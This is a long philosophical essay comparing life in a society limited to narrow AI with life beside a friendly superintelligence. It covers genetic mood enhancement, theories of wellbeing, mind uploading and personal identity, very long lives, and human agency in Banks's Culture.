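Changing the brain may improve mood more than money does. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) predicts that people will rewrite the genes that govern mood, using narrow AI to help model each change beforehand. He hopes for "gradients of lifelong bliss", in which mood still rises and falls with events but always stays good. People could not have unpleasant experiences because their brains would lack the molecular machinery for them.

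The bounded society could try this, since gene therapy and single-purpose programs are within its limits. But Pearce expects people to go further, with the same editing raising intelligence until biological humans become superintelligent. The bounded society would have to treat mood without setting off that growth in intellect, and biologists may find the two hard to separate. Pearce cites, for example, a strain of mice that learned better after scientists gave them extra copies of a receptor gene, but also felt more pain.

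Pearce wants to recalibrate the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people's happiness to return to a personal baseline, or set point, after good and bad events. If everyone always returned to a fixed baseline, only changing people's biology could make them lastingly happier, and better circumstances never would. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, however, summarises evidence that people can fully adapt to some large shocks, but that unemployment and marriage can permanently change their wellbeing. This means set points can move, as Pearce's proposal requires, but also that ordinary life events can move them.

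The heritability of wellbeing averages about 42%, meaning that about 42% of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, according to *Functional Variation in the FAAH Gene Is Directly Associated with Subjective Well-Being* (Bornscheuer, Lundin and colleagues, 2023). This figure doesn't indicate how happy someone with a redesigned genome could be. Single-letter differences in DNA account for only about 6% of that heritability so far, so nobody has a short list of genes to edit.

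*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes a woman in Scotland whose case is the closest thing to a natural test of Pearce's claim. At 66 she had a hand operation that is normally very painful. She needed nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards and rated her pain at zero out of ten. Cuts and burns had been painless all her life, and she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning. She reported that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

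The researchers sequenced the protein-coding genes of the patient, her mother and her two children, and found no convincing cause. They then searched the patient's whole genome for missing or duplicated stretches, and found that about 8,000 letters of DNA were missing from one copy of chromosome 1, just beyond a gene called FAAH. This gene makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which the body produces and which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The missing stretch contained the beginning of another gene, which the team named FAAH-OUT. The patient also had a common variant of FAAH that weakens the enzyme. Her son, who had the deletion but not the variant, was partly insensitive to pain, while her mother and daughter had no deletion and felt pain normally. The patient's blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four unrelated people, and about three times as much of two related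 substances.

Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) published a follow-up, *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*. They cut the same stretch out of one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells, and FAAH activity fell by about half. They also grew skin cells from the patient and from four healthy women. The activity of more than 1,100 genes differed at least twofold between her cells and the others'. One of these genes, about ten times as active in her cells, makes BDNF, a protein with known antidepressant effects.

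These papers give good evidence that the deletion suppresses FAAH, but weaker evidence that it explains the patient's good mood. She is one person, and her cheerfulness may have other causes. Skin cells are also a poor guide to what happens in a brain, and so many genes are altered that nobody can yet tell which changes matter.

The common FAAH variant, which weakens the enzyme, is also linked to mood, but its carriers report lower wellbeing. Bornscheuer and colleagues measured the wellbeing of 2,822 people in Stockholm twice, three years apart. Each copy of the variant was associated with a score about half a point lower on a 30-point scale. Data on 126,132 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, also linked the normal version to greater happiness. An earlier study had found the reverse, but it compared national averages rather than individuals. The patient's combination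 of mutations presumably weakens the enzyme much more than the variant alone, so these results don't establish how her mutations affect her mood. They do suggest that gene editors couldn't make people steadily happier by turning this one gene down.

The patient's questionnaires count symptoms of anxiety and depression, so a score of zero means only that she had none. Like Kahneman and Deaton's questions, they can't distinguish contentment from bliss.

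Her high floor also had drawbacks. She forgot words in the middle of sentences, and her hip joint degenerated severely without hurting. Pearce wants to replace pain with milder signals, but she had lost much of the signal. The bounded society could protect such people with sensors and regular check-ups, but it would first need a safe treatment. Mikaeili and colleagues report that over 20 years researchers had developed many drugs to block the FAAH enzyme, and that none had reached patients. One caused a lethal brain syndrome in a trial, apparently by acting on other targets in the body.

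A much higher minimum level of wellbeing still looks attainable for the bounded society. At least one person has lived into her seventies with hardly any pain, fear or low mood, and nobody diagnosed anything unusual until she was 66. There is no comparable evidence that biology can raise the maximum. Pearce acknowledges that proper trials of such changes in long-lived humans would take decades, but a society whose members expect to live another 110 years could wait for the results.

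### Experiences beyond the human range

Bostrom has argued that the best experiences may lie far beyond anything humans have felt. A chimpanzee doesn't have the brainpower to understand human ambitions, philosophy or the subtleties of human friendship. In another of his examples, great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans can think of no greater benefit than having a lot of bananas. There is no reason to think that humans evolved free of all such limits, so the thoughts and feelings open to us are probably a tiny part of what is possible. Some of the rest may be extremely valuable, and Bostrom concludes that because we can't rule this out, we have a reason to explore them.

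His premise that humans occupy a small part of the range of possible minds is very plausible. Nobody can picture a sphere in 200 dimensions or remember every book in the Library of Congress, and some animals have senses that we lack. His premise that the rest of the range contains better experiences is less certain. It also includes experiences worse than any human has suffered, and many that are merely strange. A friendly superintelligence might find the good experiences and avoid the others. The argument gives us a reason to explore carefully, but it doesn't establish that the post-singularity society would be happier.

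Some of what Bostrom describes doesn't require superintelligence either. The bounded society could build an implant that might let people see infrared light or sense magnetic fields. It could not offer an experience that only a vastly greater mind can have, as Soares also argued. For a hedonist, this limit matters if the most pleasant experiences need such a mind. Pearce observes that the most intense experiences, such as agony and blind panic, are evolutionarily ancient, while abstract thought is barely noticeable as a feeling. If the same is true of pleasure, a brain of human size could come close to the most intense pleasure possible. This is less reassuring for the bounded society if pleasures should be ranked by quality as well as intensity, as John Stuart Mill held.

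A friendly superintelligence could presumably provide any treatment for mood that the bounded society's doctors could. Under hedonism, the bounded society is therefore better only if something about living with superintelligence makes people feel worse. People might feel worse if they compare themselves with smarter machines as they do with richer neighbours, although treatment might help with that too. Uploading is a greater risk for a hedonist, because an upload that felt nothing would have no wellbeing, and Pearce sees no sign that digital computers are conscious.

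### Desires that technology can rewrite

On a desire theory of wellbeing, neither society is better for everyone as long as people keep their present desires. Someone who wants to see the year 3000, or to learn the answers to open questions in physics, would get more of what they want in the post-singularity society. The bounded society might well be better for a person who wants to run a small farm among people who make their own decisions.

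Both societies could change what people want. Drugs and gene therapy can alter motivation, and a superintelligence could do so more precisely, or just by being very persuasive. Suppose a woman has ten equally strong desires and has satisfied nine of them. If wellbeing is the share of desires satisfied, hers is 90%, and a technician who deletes the tenth desire raises it to 100% without giving her anything. If wellbeing is the number of desires satisfied, he can add ten that will be satisfied anyway, such as a desire for the sun to rise, and raise her total from 9 to 19. On either measure, the easiest way to raise her score is to change her desires, and the score then no longer measures how well she is doing.

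In the 1980s, Parfit raised a version of this problem by imagining an offer to make you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure. Every morning you would wake with a very strong desire for another dose, which you could always satisfy. If each satisfied desire makes a life better, you should accept, but hardly anyone would want to. Parfit suggested counting only what he called global desires, which concern one's life as a whole. On this view most people should refuse the offer, because they would prefer a life without the addiction. But a technician who could alter people's desires thoroughly enough could change their global desires too.

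If we instead counted only the desires people had before anyone altered them, we would need a way to distinguish tampering from the ordinary changes that come with education or falling in love. Bostrom draws on a more flexible account by the philosopher David Lewis, on which something is a value for you if you would want to want it when fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A desire a technician planted counts only if it passes this test. Things that nobody wants yet may also pass, so the goods of a greater mind could already be among our values.

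It is hard to become fully acquainted with experiences that require a greater mind. Someone born deaf would need to hear to know what music is like, and we would need the greater mind to know what these experiences are like. Getting it might change what we want, and Lewis's test would then give us the preferences of the person we had become. That person would quite likely approve of the change, but an addict also wants the next dose, so approval alone would not show that the change was good.

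The test is more reliable for small steps, because people can remember what they valued before and compare. Bostrom also thinks careful, gradual exploration may be indispensable for understanding the options. Desire theories therefore have fairly clear implications for the bounded society, since people already know what health, leisure and company are like, but their implications for life with a radically different mind are much less certain.

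### Goods that depend on human limits

List theorists don't have this problem, because on their view friendship stays valuable even if a technician removes the wish for it. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument that more matters than how life feels. In this thought experiment, scientists can float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose your experiences two years at a time, and once inside you believe they are really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse. He argued that we want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

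If people are right to refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, hedonism is false. But they may refuse only because they prefer the life they are used to. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. Roughly half wanted to stay. So attachment to the familiar may explain part of the reluctance Nozick expected, although a hedonist still has to explain why anyone would leave a pleasant simulation.

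A virtual world in the post-singularity society need not be an experience machine. If two conscious uploads become friends in a simulated garden, their friendship is real, whereas a person in Nozick's machine only has the experience of making friends. The garden is still artificial, so someone who values contact with a deeper reality may object. The bounded society has a related problem if its doctors keep everyone cheerful whatever happens. A person who stays calm in danger may be out of touch with the situation, and an objective list theorist could count that as a loss.

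Nozick also imagined a result machine, which produces in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself. A superintelligence that does everything for people would be close to such a machine, and how much they would lose depends on how valuable it is for people to achieve things themselves.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, things that people are really able to do and be, and thinks a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each. The list is a standard of justice rather than a complete theory of wellbeing, but it is detailed enough to show which goods might depend on human limits. In her essay "Transcending Humanity", in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she discusses Homer's Odysseus, who turns down a goddess's offer of immortality and goes home to his mortal wife. Nussbaum argues that some human virtues make sense only for beings with limits. Gods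 who can't die have little use for courage, and an athletic contest means little to someone whose body can do anything. The table applies this idea to her ten capabilities.

| Capability | Does it depend on human limits? | The two societies |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Only because Nussbaum refers to a normal human length | People in both live far longer than today |
| Bodily health | No | Both provide it, and an upload has no organs to fail |
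| Bodily integrity | No | Both could protect people from violence |
| Senses, imagination and thought | No | Greater minds could have much more of these |
| Emotions | Partly, since grief and fear require something to lose | Loss is more common in the bounded society |
| Practical reason | Partly, since planning matters less if somebody else always plans better | Easier to preserve in the bounded society |
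| Affiliation | Partly, since people show care by meeting needs | People need one another more in the bounded society |
| Living with other species | No | Both could preserve nature |
| Play | Partly, since games need obstacles | Players in both can invent obstacles |
| Control over one's environment | No, but it requires that nobody else has overwhelming power | Harder beside superior minds |

The partial answers favour the bounded society, but they depend on people having some limits, not necessarily the present ones. A posthuman explorer who might die near a distant star could still show courage, and players with greater minds would need harder games. A friendly superintelligence might remove such dangers and needs, but it could leave some of them in place if people asked.

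Someone who values limits for their own sake also has trouble defending the bounded society, which has removed many of them. It has less disease to bear bravely and fewer poor people to help than our world. If removing such limits always made life worse, we should prefer the present world to the bounded society, and perhaps the Middle Ages to the present. Nussbaum doesn't accept this, because she thinks people should keep fighting hunger and disease. She therefore needs a way to decide which limits to keep, and the value of limits in general can't provide one. On a list theory, the comparison depends on how much knowledge and imagination matter compared with the goods that people get from needing one another and running their own affairs.

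### Values that belong to a species

To help decide how far enhancement should go, the philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes two kinds in *Humanity's End* (2010). Moderate enhancement keeps people's abilities within or close to the present human range, while radical enhancement takes them far beyond it. He argues that some values are relative to a species, so members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Human love, music and sport suit human minds and bodies. A radically enhanced being might get nothing from them, and the goods it gained instead might be worth little to us.

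On this view, a greater improvement in someone's abilities can be worth less to that person than a smaller one, because moderate enhancement gives people more of what they already value, while radical enhancement may cut them off from it. Agar develops the point in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), partly by discussing how people engage with one another's performances. A spectator at a marathon has some idea of what it is like to run until your legs hurt. She could admire a being that covered the distance in a minute, as she admires a fast train, but she couldn't imagine herself in its place.

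Agar is not reassured by the reply that radically enhanced people would be glad they had changed. He cites the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless copies, who assure the remaining humans that they will be content once they are replaced too. The humans are right to resist, because the copies' contentment is no evidence that the change is good by human standards.

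Bostrom had already given an answer as a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. He agrees that we should favour human beings, but he thinks we should do so by helping them realise their ideals, some of which may lie outside the range of lives open to us now. Someone who loves mathematics already cares about truths that no human will ever understand, so gaining a greater mind that could understand them would satisfy an interest she has today. Agar can reply that this works only for values that survive the change, while he is concerned about values that would be lost.

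A transhumanist can also break the change into small steps. If each moderate enhancement is better for the person who takes it, a long series of them seems better too, even if it ends with a radically enhanced mind. The argument is sound if the standard for what counts as better stays the same throughout. On Agar's view the standard changes as the person does, so someone could see each step as an improvement when they take it, even if they would have seen the final result as a loss at the start. Growing up is somewhat similar, since adults lose interest in most of what delighted them at six, yet few people think growing up is bad for children. Agar therefore needs to explain why becoming posthuman is different. He could point out that adults still understand what children enjoy and can share it with them, which a radically enhanced being might be unable to do.

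It is also unclear why the species should be the relevant group. Some people get nothing from music or sport, and these activities have little value for them, even though they are as human as anyone else. This suggests that value depends on individual psychology. Agar's argument would still apply to anyone whose psychology changed enough, but it would not set one limit for the whole species. A person who cares mostly about mathematics could be enhanced a great deal without losing much, while someone who cares most about family dinners might have reason to stop early.

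If Agar is right about people like the second, they have a good reason to turn down radical enhancement. This does not show that the bounded society is better for them, because a friendly superintelligence could offer them only moderate enhancement. His argument counts against the post-singularity society only if living there would push people into changing more than is good for them, or if the things they value would suffer when their friends and children changed without them.

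## Mind uploading and very long lives

Bostrom calculated the 1,400 years of life in the post-singularity society for rejuvenated biological bodies with a death rate of about 0.07% a year, so the figure doesn't depend on uploading. He adds that uploads with regular backups could live vastly longer.

### How uploading would work

Bostrom's three steps begin with an already preserved brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier step, in which researchers record how neurons fire while the brain is alive. They sometimes switch particular neurons on or off to see how others respond. They need these recordings because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. After the person has died and technicians have sliced and scanned the brain, software traces the neurons and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then adjust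 a model of the brain until it reproduces the recordings, and connect it to a robotic or simulated body.

A language model trained on a person's diary could write in their style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. Zanichelli and colleagues call such a model a simulation, because it matches the person's outputs without reproducing their causes. An emulation, which is the only serious candidate for an upload, reproduces those causes, so it would either have the memory or report that the memory was missing.

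Advocates claim several advantages for uploads. Technicians could store a copy and restart the person from it after an accident, run several copies at once, or run the mind faster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects as large a gain in speed as Bostrom does, partly because signals travel at about 100 metres per second in a brain and 300 million in a computer. Finally, an upload has no organs that can fail. The bounded society can partly match this last advantage with good medicine, but it cannot back up or copy a person, or speed up a mind enough to fit a century of experience into a week.

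In 2026 nobody was close to uploading a person. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one had recorded over 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, and the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show its synapses was about one cubic millimetre. Complete wiring maps existed only for small animals such as the fruit fly. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body, and the virtual fly walked, cleaned its head and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years. But *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explained that the published brain model behind such work takes only the wiring and the number of contacts from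 the map. Its makers gave every neuron the same threshold and timing, and only some of their predictions held up in live flies. After programmers used another fly map to play video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". One of the demonstrations worked on only one piece of music and made little use of the fly's vision. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both forecast a human emulation within a few decades, but the forecasts aren't independent, because both come from contributors to the same 2025 report.

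### Whether an upload would be conscious

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides the question of whether a person would survive uploading into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. If it would not be conscious, the second question hardly matters. Biological theories of consciousness imply that no computer can be conscious. Functionalist theories imply that a computer can be, provided its parts affect one another as the parts of a brain do. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, though he admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, any more than they know how neurons do.

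In his main argument, he imagines tiny machines that each learn to do one neuron's job and then replace that neuron. If every replacement responds exactly as the neuron did, the person behaves just as before and keeps saying that they are conscious. By the time no neurons are left, the person's consciousness has either vanished suddenly, faded gradually or lasted throughout.

If consciousness vanished suddenly, a single replacement must have ended it. We can divide that replacement into smaller ones until replacing one neuron, or part of one, separates a full mental life from none, which is very hard to believe. If consciousness faded gradually, somebody halfway through might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that a person who reasons normally could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes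 that consciousness would last through the replacement, and that a complete upload would be conscious too.

The philosopher John Searle would reject this conclusion. In his best-known thought experiment, he sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. He thinks computers likewise manipulate symbols that mean nothing to them. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) describes how gradual replacement would go if Searle were right. It would be like having Alzheimer's disease and an electronic assistant that supplies every name you forget, except that you wouldn't know you had the assistant. You would still perform every task, so you would never notice your mind shrinking.

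Agar's comparison makes fading easier to imagine, and some real patients deny that they have gone blind. But those patients walk into furniture, and doctors can usually find damage that explains the false belief. Chalmers's half-replaced person would have no such damage, unless having silicon parts is itself the damage, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers's argument therefore makes fading look unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Asking uploads whether they are conscious wouldn't settle the question, because a perfect copy would say yes either way.

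The argument also applies only to perfect replacements. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which details an emulation needs. Candidates include hormones, specific proteins and brain cells other than neurons. An upload that omitted something important could behave almost normally and still lack some of the original's experience. Agar worries that thought may not be conscious above a certain speed, since the brain's fastest work, such as keeping us upright, is unconscious. Engineers could avoid this risk by running uploads slowly, but they would then give up speed, one of the main attractions of uploading.

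### Whether an upload would be you

An upload might be conscious and still not be the person who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if somebody killed Chalmers, the twin's survival wouldn't save him. So two beings can have the same organisation without being the same person.

The copy objection builds on this. Suppose technicians scan Dave without harming him and start running an upload of him. There are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and marriage, while DigiDave is a copy. Suppose instead that the scan destroys Dave's brain. DigiDave is exactly as he was in the first case. If he wasn't Dave then, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn him into Dave.

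Someone who thinks people survive uploading can reply that a person continues as whoever is most closely connected to them, which would be DigiDave once BioDave is gone. But then whether Dave survives depends on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers prefers a reply from Derek Parfit's work on division. In his example, surgeons put the two halves of your brain into two bodies, and both people wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, since they are two people, and neither is a better candidate than the other. Yet this seems much better than dying. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to you, which two people can have, and not that this person is identical to you.

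Parfit's reply weakens the copy objection a good deal, but it doesn't remove every reason to care about being the original. BioDave, about to be shot, would probably take little comfort in knowing that DigiDave is fine. A follower of Parfit would say that BioDave loses only the experiences he has had since the scan, so he should be much less afraid than he is. Few people could feel that way. But our fear may be a poor guide, since it evolved in creatures that couldn't be copied.

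Gradual replacement gives a second argument for survival. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. No single replacement seems to kill Dave, and if he is the same person after each step, he is the same person at the end. Chalmers then speeds the process up to hours, minutes and seconds, until it is hardly different from replacing the whole brain at once. A critic can answer that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave dies a little each month, or that he survives because of the intermediate stages. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading but would hesitate before the instant, destructive kind. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject any such preference for the gradual method. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, accepts that the particular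 individual doesn't survive uploading, but thinks that preserving the type of person may be worth that loss.

Philosophers are far from agreeing on whether a person would survive uploading. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a related case, a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. About 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and 31% the view that you die.

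### Agar's wager

Agar treats uploading as a bet, modelled on Pascal's wager, rather than trying to settle these questions. If you refuse to upload, you live on with whatever improvements a biological brain can take. If you upload, you either live on with much greater powers, if Kurzweil is right, or die and are replaced by a machine, if Searle is right. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80% sure that computers can think should refuse.

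The philosopher Neil Levy objected that almost everything we do carries some risk of death, so a small risk can't make uploading irrational. Agar then conceded that the probabilities matter, as John Danaher recounts in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014). Agar still thinks the risk is high enough to make uploading irrational, because intelligent people with the same evidence disagree about machine consciousness and nobody should bet their life on a disputed philosophical view. Danaher points out that this mostly restates the wager.

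We can work out how large the risk would have to be. Let *p* be the chance that the upload is a conscious continuation of you, *U* the number of years it would live, and *B* the number of biological years you give up. Destructive uploading raises your expected years of life only if

*pU* > *B*, or *p* > *B*/*U*.

| Biological years given up | Years as an upload | Lowest *p* that justifies uploading |
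|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,400 | 8% |
| 700 | 1,400 | 50% |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 100% |
| 1,400 | 14,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 1,400 | 0.07% |

The first row would apply to someone in the bounded society who was unexpectedly offered uploading. People in the post-singularity society are closer to the third and fourth rows, because they can already expect to live 1,400 years. They gain nothing from uploading unless uploads live longer than that. Agar saw this early, and his argument depends on doctors greatly extending biological life before anyone can upload. Danaher replies that the order in which the technologies arrive doesn't matter to the person deciding, who only needs to know which ones are available.

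At Agar's figure of 80%, uploading adds expected years whenever the upload would live more than 1.25 times as long as the body. To refuse, Agar must think the extra years and powers are worth much less than they appear. He compares them to prize money. Most people prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million brings most of the benefit. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, the threshold in the first row would rise from 8% to 28%, still far below 80%. Someone who refuses at 80% must think a successful upload's whole life would be less than 25% better than the biological one. Agar does think so, partly because a radically enhanced parent might stop caring about their children. His wager therefore depends at least as much on his view that values are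 relative to a species as on doubts about consciousness.

However, his 80% covers only the chance that computers can think. Someone who accepts that figure but is only 60% sure that a conscious upload would be them should set *p* at 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, which is too low for the second row. A follower of Parfit can ignore the extra doubt, because on Parfit's view a conscious upload with the right connections has everything that matters.

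Agar makes an exception for the terminally ill, who have little to lose, and the last row of the table supports him. At the point of death *B* is close to zero, so almost any chance is worth taking, unless the upload might suffer or the procedure would use money that others need. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* urges people to take that chance even before uploading exists, by preserving their brains at death for later scanning, but Chalmers notes that nobody knows whether freezing a brain keeps enough information.

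People who wait until the end of life to upload also keep their biological years. If *q* is the chance that technicians get a usable scan when someone dies, that person can expect *B* + *qpU* years by waiting and *pU* by uploading now. If *B* = 1,400, *U* = 14,000 and *p* = 80%, waiting gives more expected years only if *q* is above 87.5%. That may be hard to achieve, because Bostrom's 1,400-year figure comes from an age group that mostly dies from accidents and other external causes, which can destroy the brain.

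A scan that leaves the brain intact would remove this difficulty. People could be scanned every week without giving up any biological years, and a fatal accident would then erase at most a week. There is no reason to refuse if only expected years matter. But this kind of backup is also the most exposed to the copy objection, since the original and the copy could easily exist side by side. If that objection is right, the backup would comfort your family but would not extend your own life.

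### Uploads without superintelligence

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson works out what might happen if uploading came before any other human-level AI. He calls the uploads ems, and the main change in their economy is that employers can copy workers. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an em whose work earns $20. Anyone who makes another copy can keep the difference, so investors keep copying until competition brings wages down to little more than $1. Human wages rarely fall that far in a fast-growing economy because it takes about twenty years to raise a new worker, while a new em would be ready almost at once.

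Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, perhaps fewer than a thousand. They would work for most of their waking hours, since an em who wanted half the day off would have to compete with a copy who didn't. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human. Many would be short-lived copies that do one task and then end or retire to a much slower speed. The population would grow enormously. Biological humans would stop working, and those with investments would live on them.

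Hanson thinks most of these lives would be worth living. Ems need never be hungry, ill or in pain, their virtual surroundings could be beautiful, and very productive people often enjoy their work. He also expects ems to see the end of a short-lived copy as more like forgetting an afternoon than dying. Parfit would roughly agree if another copy with the same past carries on. The comparison is less convincing if the copy has lived apart for months and made friends of its own.

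If Hanson is right about the mood of ems, a hedonist might accept his verdict. But employers would select ems for output, and would choose miserable ones if they worked better. A desire theorist faces the problem of the technician who rewrites people's wishes, because employers would copy whoever wanted nothing but work. On a list theory, ems have real friendships and skills but little leisure and almost no security, since an em who stopped earning could not afford to keep running at full speed. By this measure, the average person is better off in the bounded society, where people work a little and nobody is poor. Whether a vast number of modest lives can outweigh that advantage is a question for population ethics.

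These hardships come from unlimited copying in a competitive market, not from uploading alone. A government that licensed copies, or required anyone who made one to provide for it, could keep wages higher. These rules would have to apply worldwide, because a city that allowed free copying would soon outproduce the others. A friendly superintelligence might enforce them, so the post-singularity society need not resemble Hanson's. His society would probably be short-lived anyway. He guesses that its whole history might take a year or two of calendar time, which for a typical em is one or two thousand years, and that something even stranger would follow.

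### Whether a very long life is worth having

All these calculations assume that later years are as good as earlier ones. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that they wouldn't be. He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. She has stayed 42 for three hundred years, and everything has become boring and cold to her. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

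Williams notes that most desires are conditional on being alive. You want dinner if you are going to be alive this evening, but dinner isn't your reason for living. What he calls a categorical desire, such as the wish to finish a book or see your children grow up, does give you a reason to be alive. He holds that an endless life is worth wanting only if the person who lives it is you and the life suits the aims you have now. If your character stays the same, he argues, you will eventually have done everything that could mean something to a person like you, and your categorical desires will run out. If your character changes enough to supply new ones, he argues, the later life will no longer serve anything you care about today.

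John Martin Fischer attacked the first half of this dilemma in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He agrees that some pleasures are self-exhausting. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can has no need to climb it again. Other pleasures, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, are repeatable and stay attractive if enough time passes in between. Fischer also observes that ordinary lives are worth living despite boring stretches, so an immortal life could be too, even with some boredom.

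Donald Bruckner also argues that people forget, that old desires return after a rest, and that people keep inventing new things to do. Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa distinguish boredom with a particular activity from Elina's habitual boredom, and argue that repetition doesn't cause the habitual kind. Elina is also an odd test case because she hid her age and outlived everyone she loved. In the post-singularity society, her friends would have had the elixir too.

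Williams thought Elina's boredom was a correct response to a life that had nothing left to offer her. A drug might cure the boredom, but that wouldn't have satisfied him, because it would be like calming someone in real danger. Fischer's reply is stronger because he gives reasons to think that life would still have something to offer.

The second half of the dilemma is harder to answer. Fischer points out that people change a great deal between 20 and 70 without regretting that they will live to be 70. They usually change for reasons they can understand, and the same could be true in a very long life. But over centuries the changes add up. If psychological connections are what matters, as Parfit argues, and they weaken with time, you may reasonably care less about yourself in the distant future.

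Suppose that your connection to your later self weakens by 10% every decade, and that you value each future year in proportion to the connection that remains. The 110 years ahead of someone in the bounded society then count as about 65 full years, and 1,400 years count as about 95. The longer life is worth less than one and a half times as much as the shorter one, instead of nearly thirteen times. The threshold for giving up 110 biological years to upload rises from 8% to about 69%. The 10% rate is only illustrative, and people who care about their whole future equally can reject the discount. Rejecting it is harder for anyone who relies on Parfit to answer the copy objection, because that answer and the discount come from the same view of what matters.

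Williams's argument concerns endless life, which neither society offers. A person in the bounded society who lives to 140 has less than half of Elina's 342 years, and far more to do than she had. In the post-singularity society, a 30-year-old with the death rate Bostrom assumes would have about an 80% chance of outliving her and a 5% chance of living another 4,200 years. The objection could apply there if Williams is right about how soon human interests run out, but he gave no general figure, and Elina's story is fiction. Even if everyone became incurably bored after 300 more years, they would have had nearly three times as many good years as people in the bounded society, and they could stop living when they chose, as she did.

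## Agency and purpose beside superior minds

People could live for centuries in good health and still have little to do and no say in what happens around them. How bad that would be depends on how much agency matters. Agency has three parts. You make a difference if things would go worse without your effort. You steer your own life if your choices and reasons determine how it goes. You share control of society if you and people like you can change its rules and direction.

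A person can have some parts of agency without others. A surgeon under a dictatorship saves lives every week but has no say in who governs her. A pensioner may vote and spend his days as he likes, but very little depends on him. A conscript guarding a vital bridge may make an enormous difference, even though his officers decide when he eats and sleeps.

Superior minds most directly threaten people's ability to make a difference. Suppose a human surgeon can raise a patient's chance of survival by 70 percentage points, from 20% without an operation to 90% with one. If a machine that saves 99% of such patients is also available, the surgeon lowers the patient's chance by nine points if she insists on operating herself. She can no longer justify using her skill, even though she is as skilled as before.

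The bounded society has the same problem in any field where it has a superhuman tool, but its surgeon could move to work that the tools do badly. A superintelligence would be better than people at practically everything, so a surgeon living alongside one would have no other field to move to. The other two parts of agency could survive, because a friendly superintelligence might let people run their own lives and might carry out whatever laws they passed.

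### The Culture and its Minds

Iain M. Banks's fictional society, the Culture, is the usual test case. Its people look however they please, have glands that release drugs on command, and live in perfect health for about 400 years before choosing to die. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the great ships and habitats. Banks wrote that the Culture could satisfy every desire from its own resources except the urge not to feel useless. It relied on good works to satisfy that urge, intervening in less advanced civilisations.

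In his 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the Culture the utopia to beat but criticizes it. Its games are very complicated but have no lasting consequences for the players. When people want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work it out themselves. They don't seem to get any cleverer over four centuries of life, and he suspects this is related to their decision to die.

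Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Minds exist at all, which he explains through C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help the lion Aslan free Narnia from the White Witch, but Aslan had begun to gather an army before they arrived, and he is the one who defeats her. Yudkowsky thinks the story would make more sense without Aslan, because the children would then have to lead the armies themselves.

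Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine the Culture with the same technology, lifespan, health, wealth, freedom and opportunity, but without any Minds to take over as main characters, and suggests they would prefer it. An imagined opponent objects that nobody could remove the Minds and keep everything else. Yudkowsky replies that the opponent has then admitted that the Minds are a drawback people accept to get other things.

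If readers share his preference, the thought experiment shows that the Minds have a drawback, but not how large it is. Someone could prefer a world without Minds, other things being equal, and still accept them in return for another thousand years of life. The bounded society comes close to Yudkowsky's imagined world in health and wealth, but not in lifespan. It also doesn't give people the chance to become more intelligent, which he considers essential.

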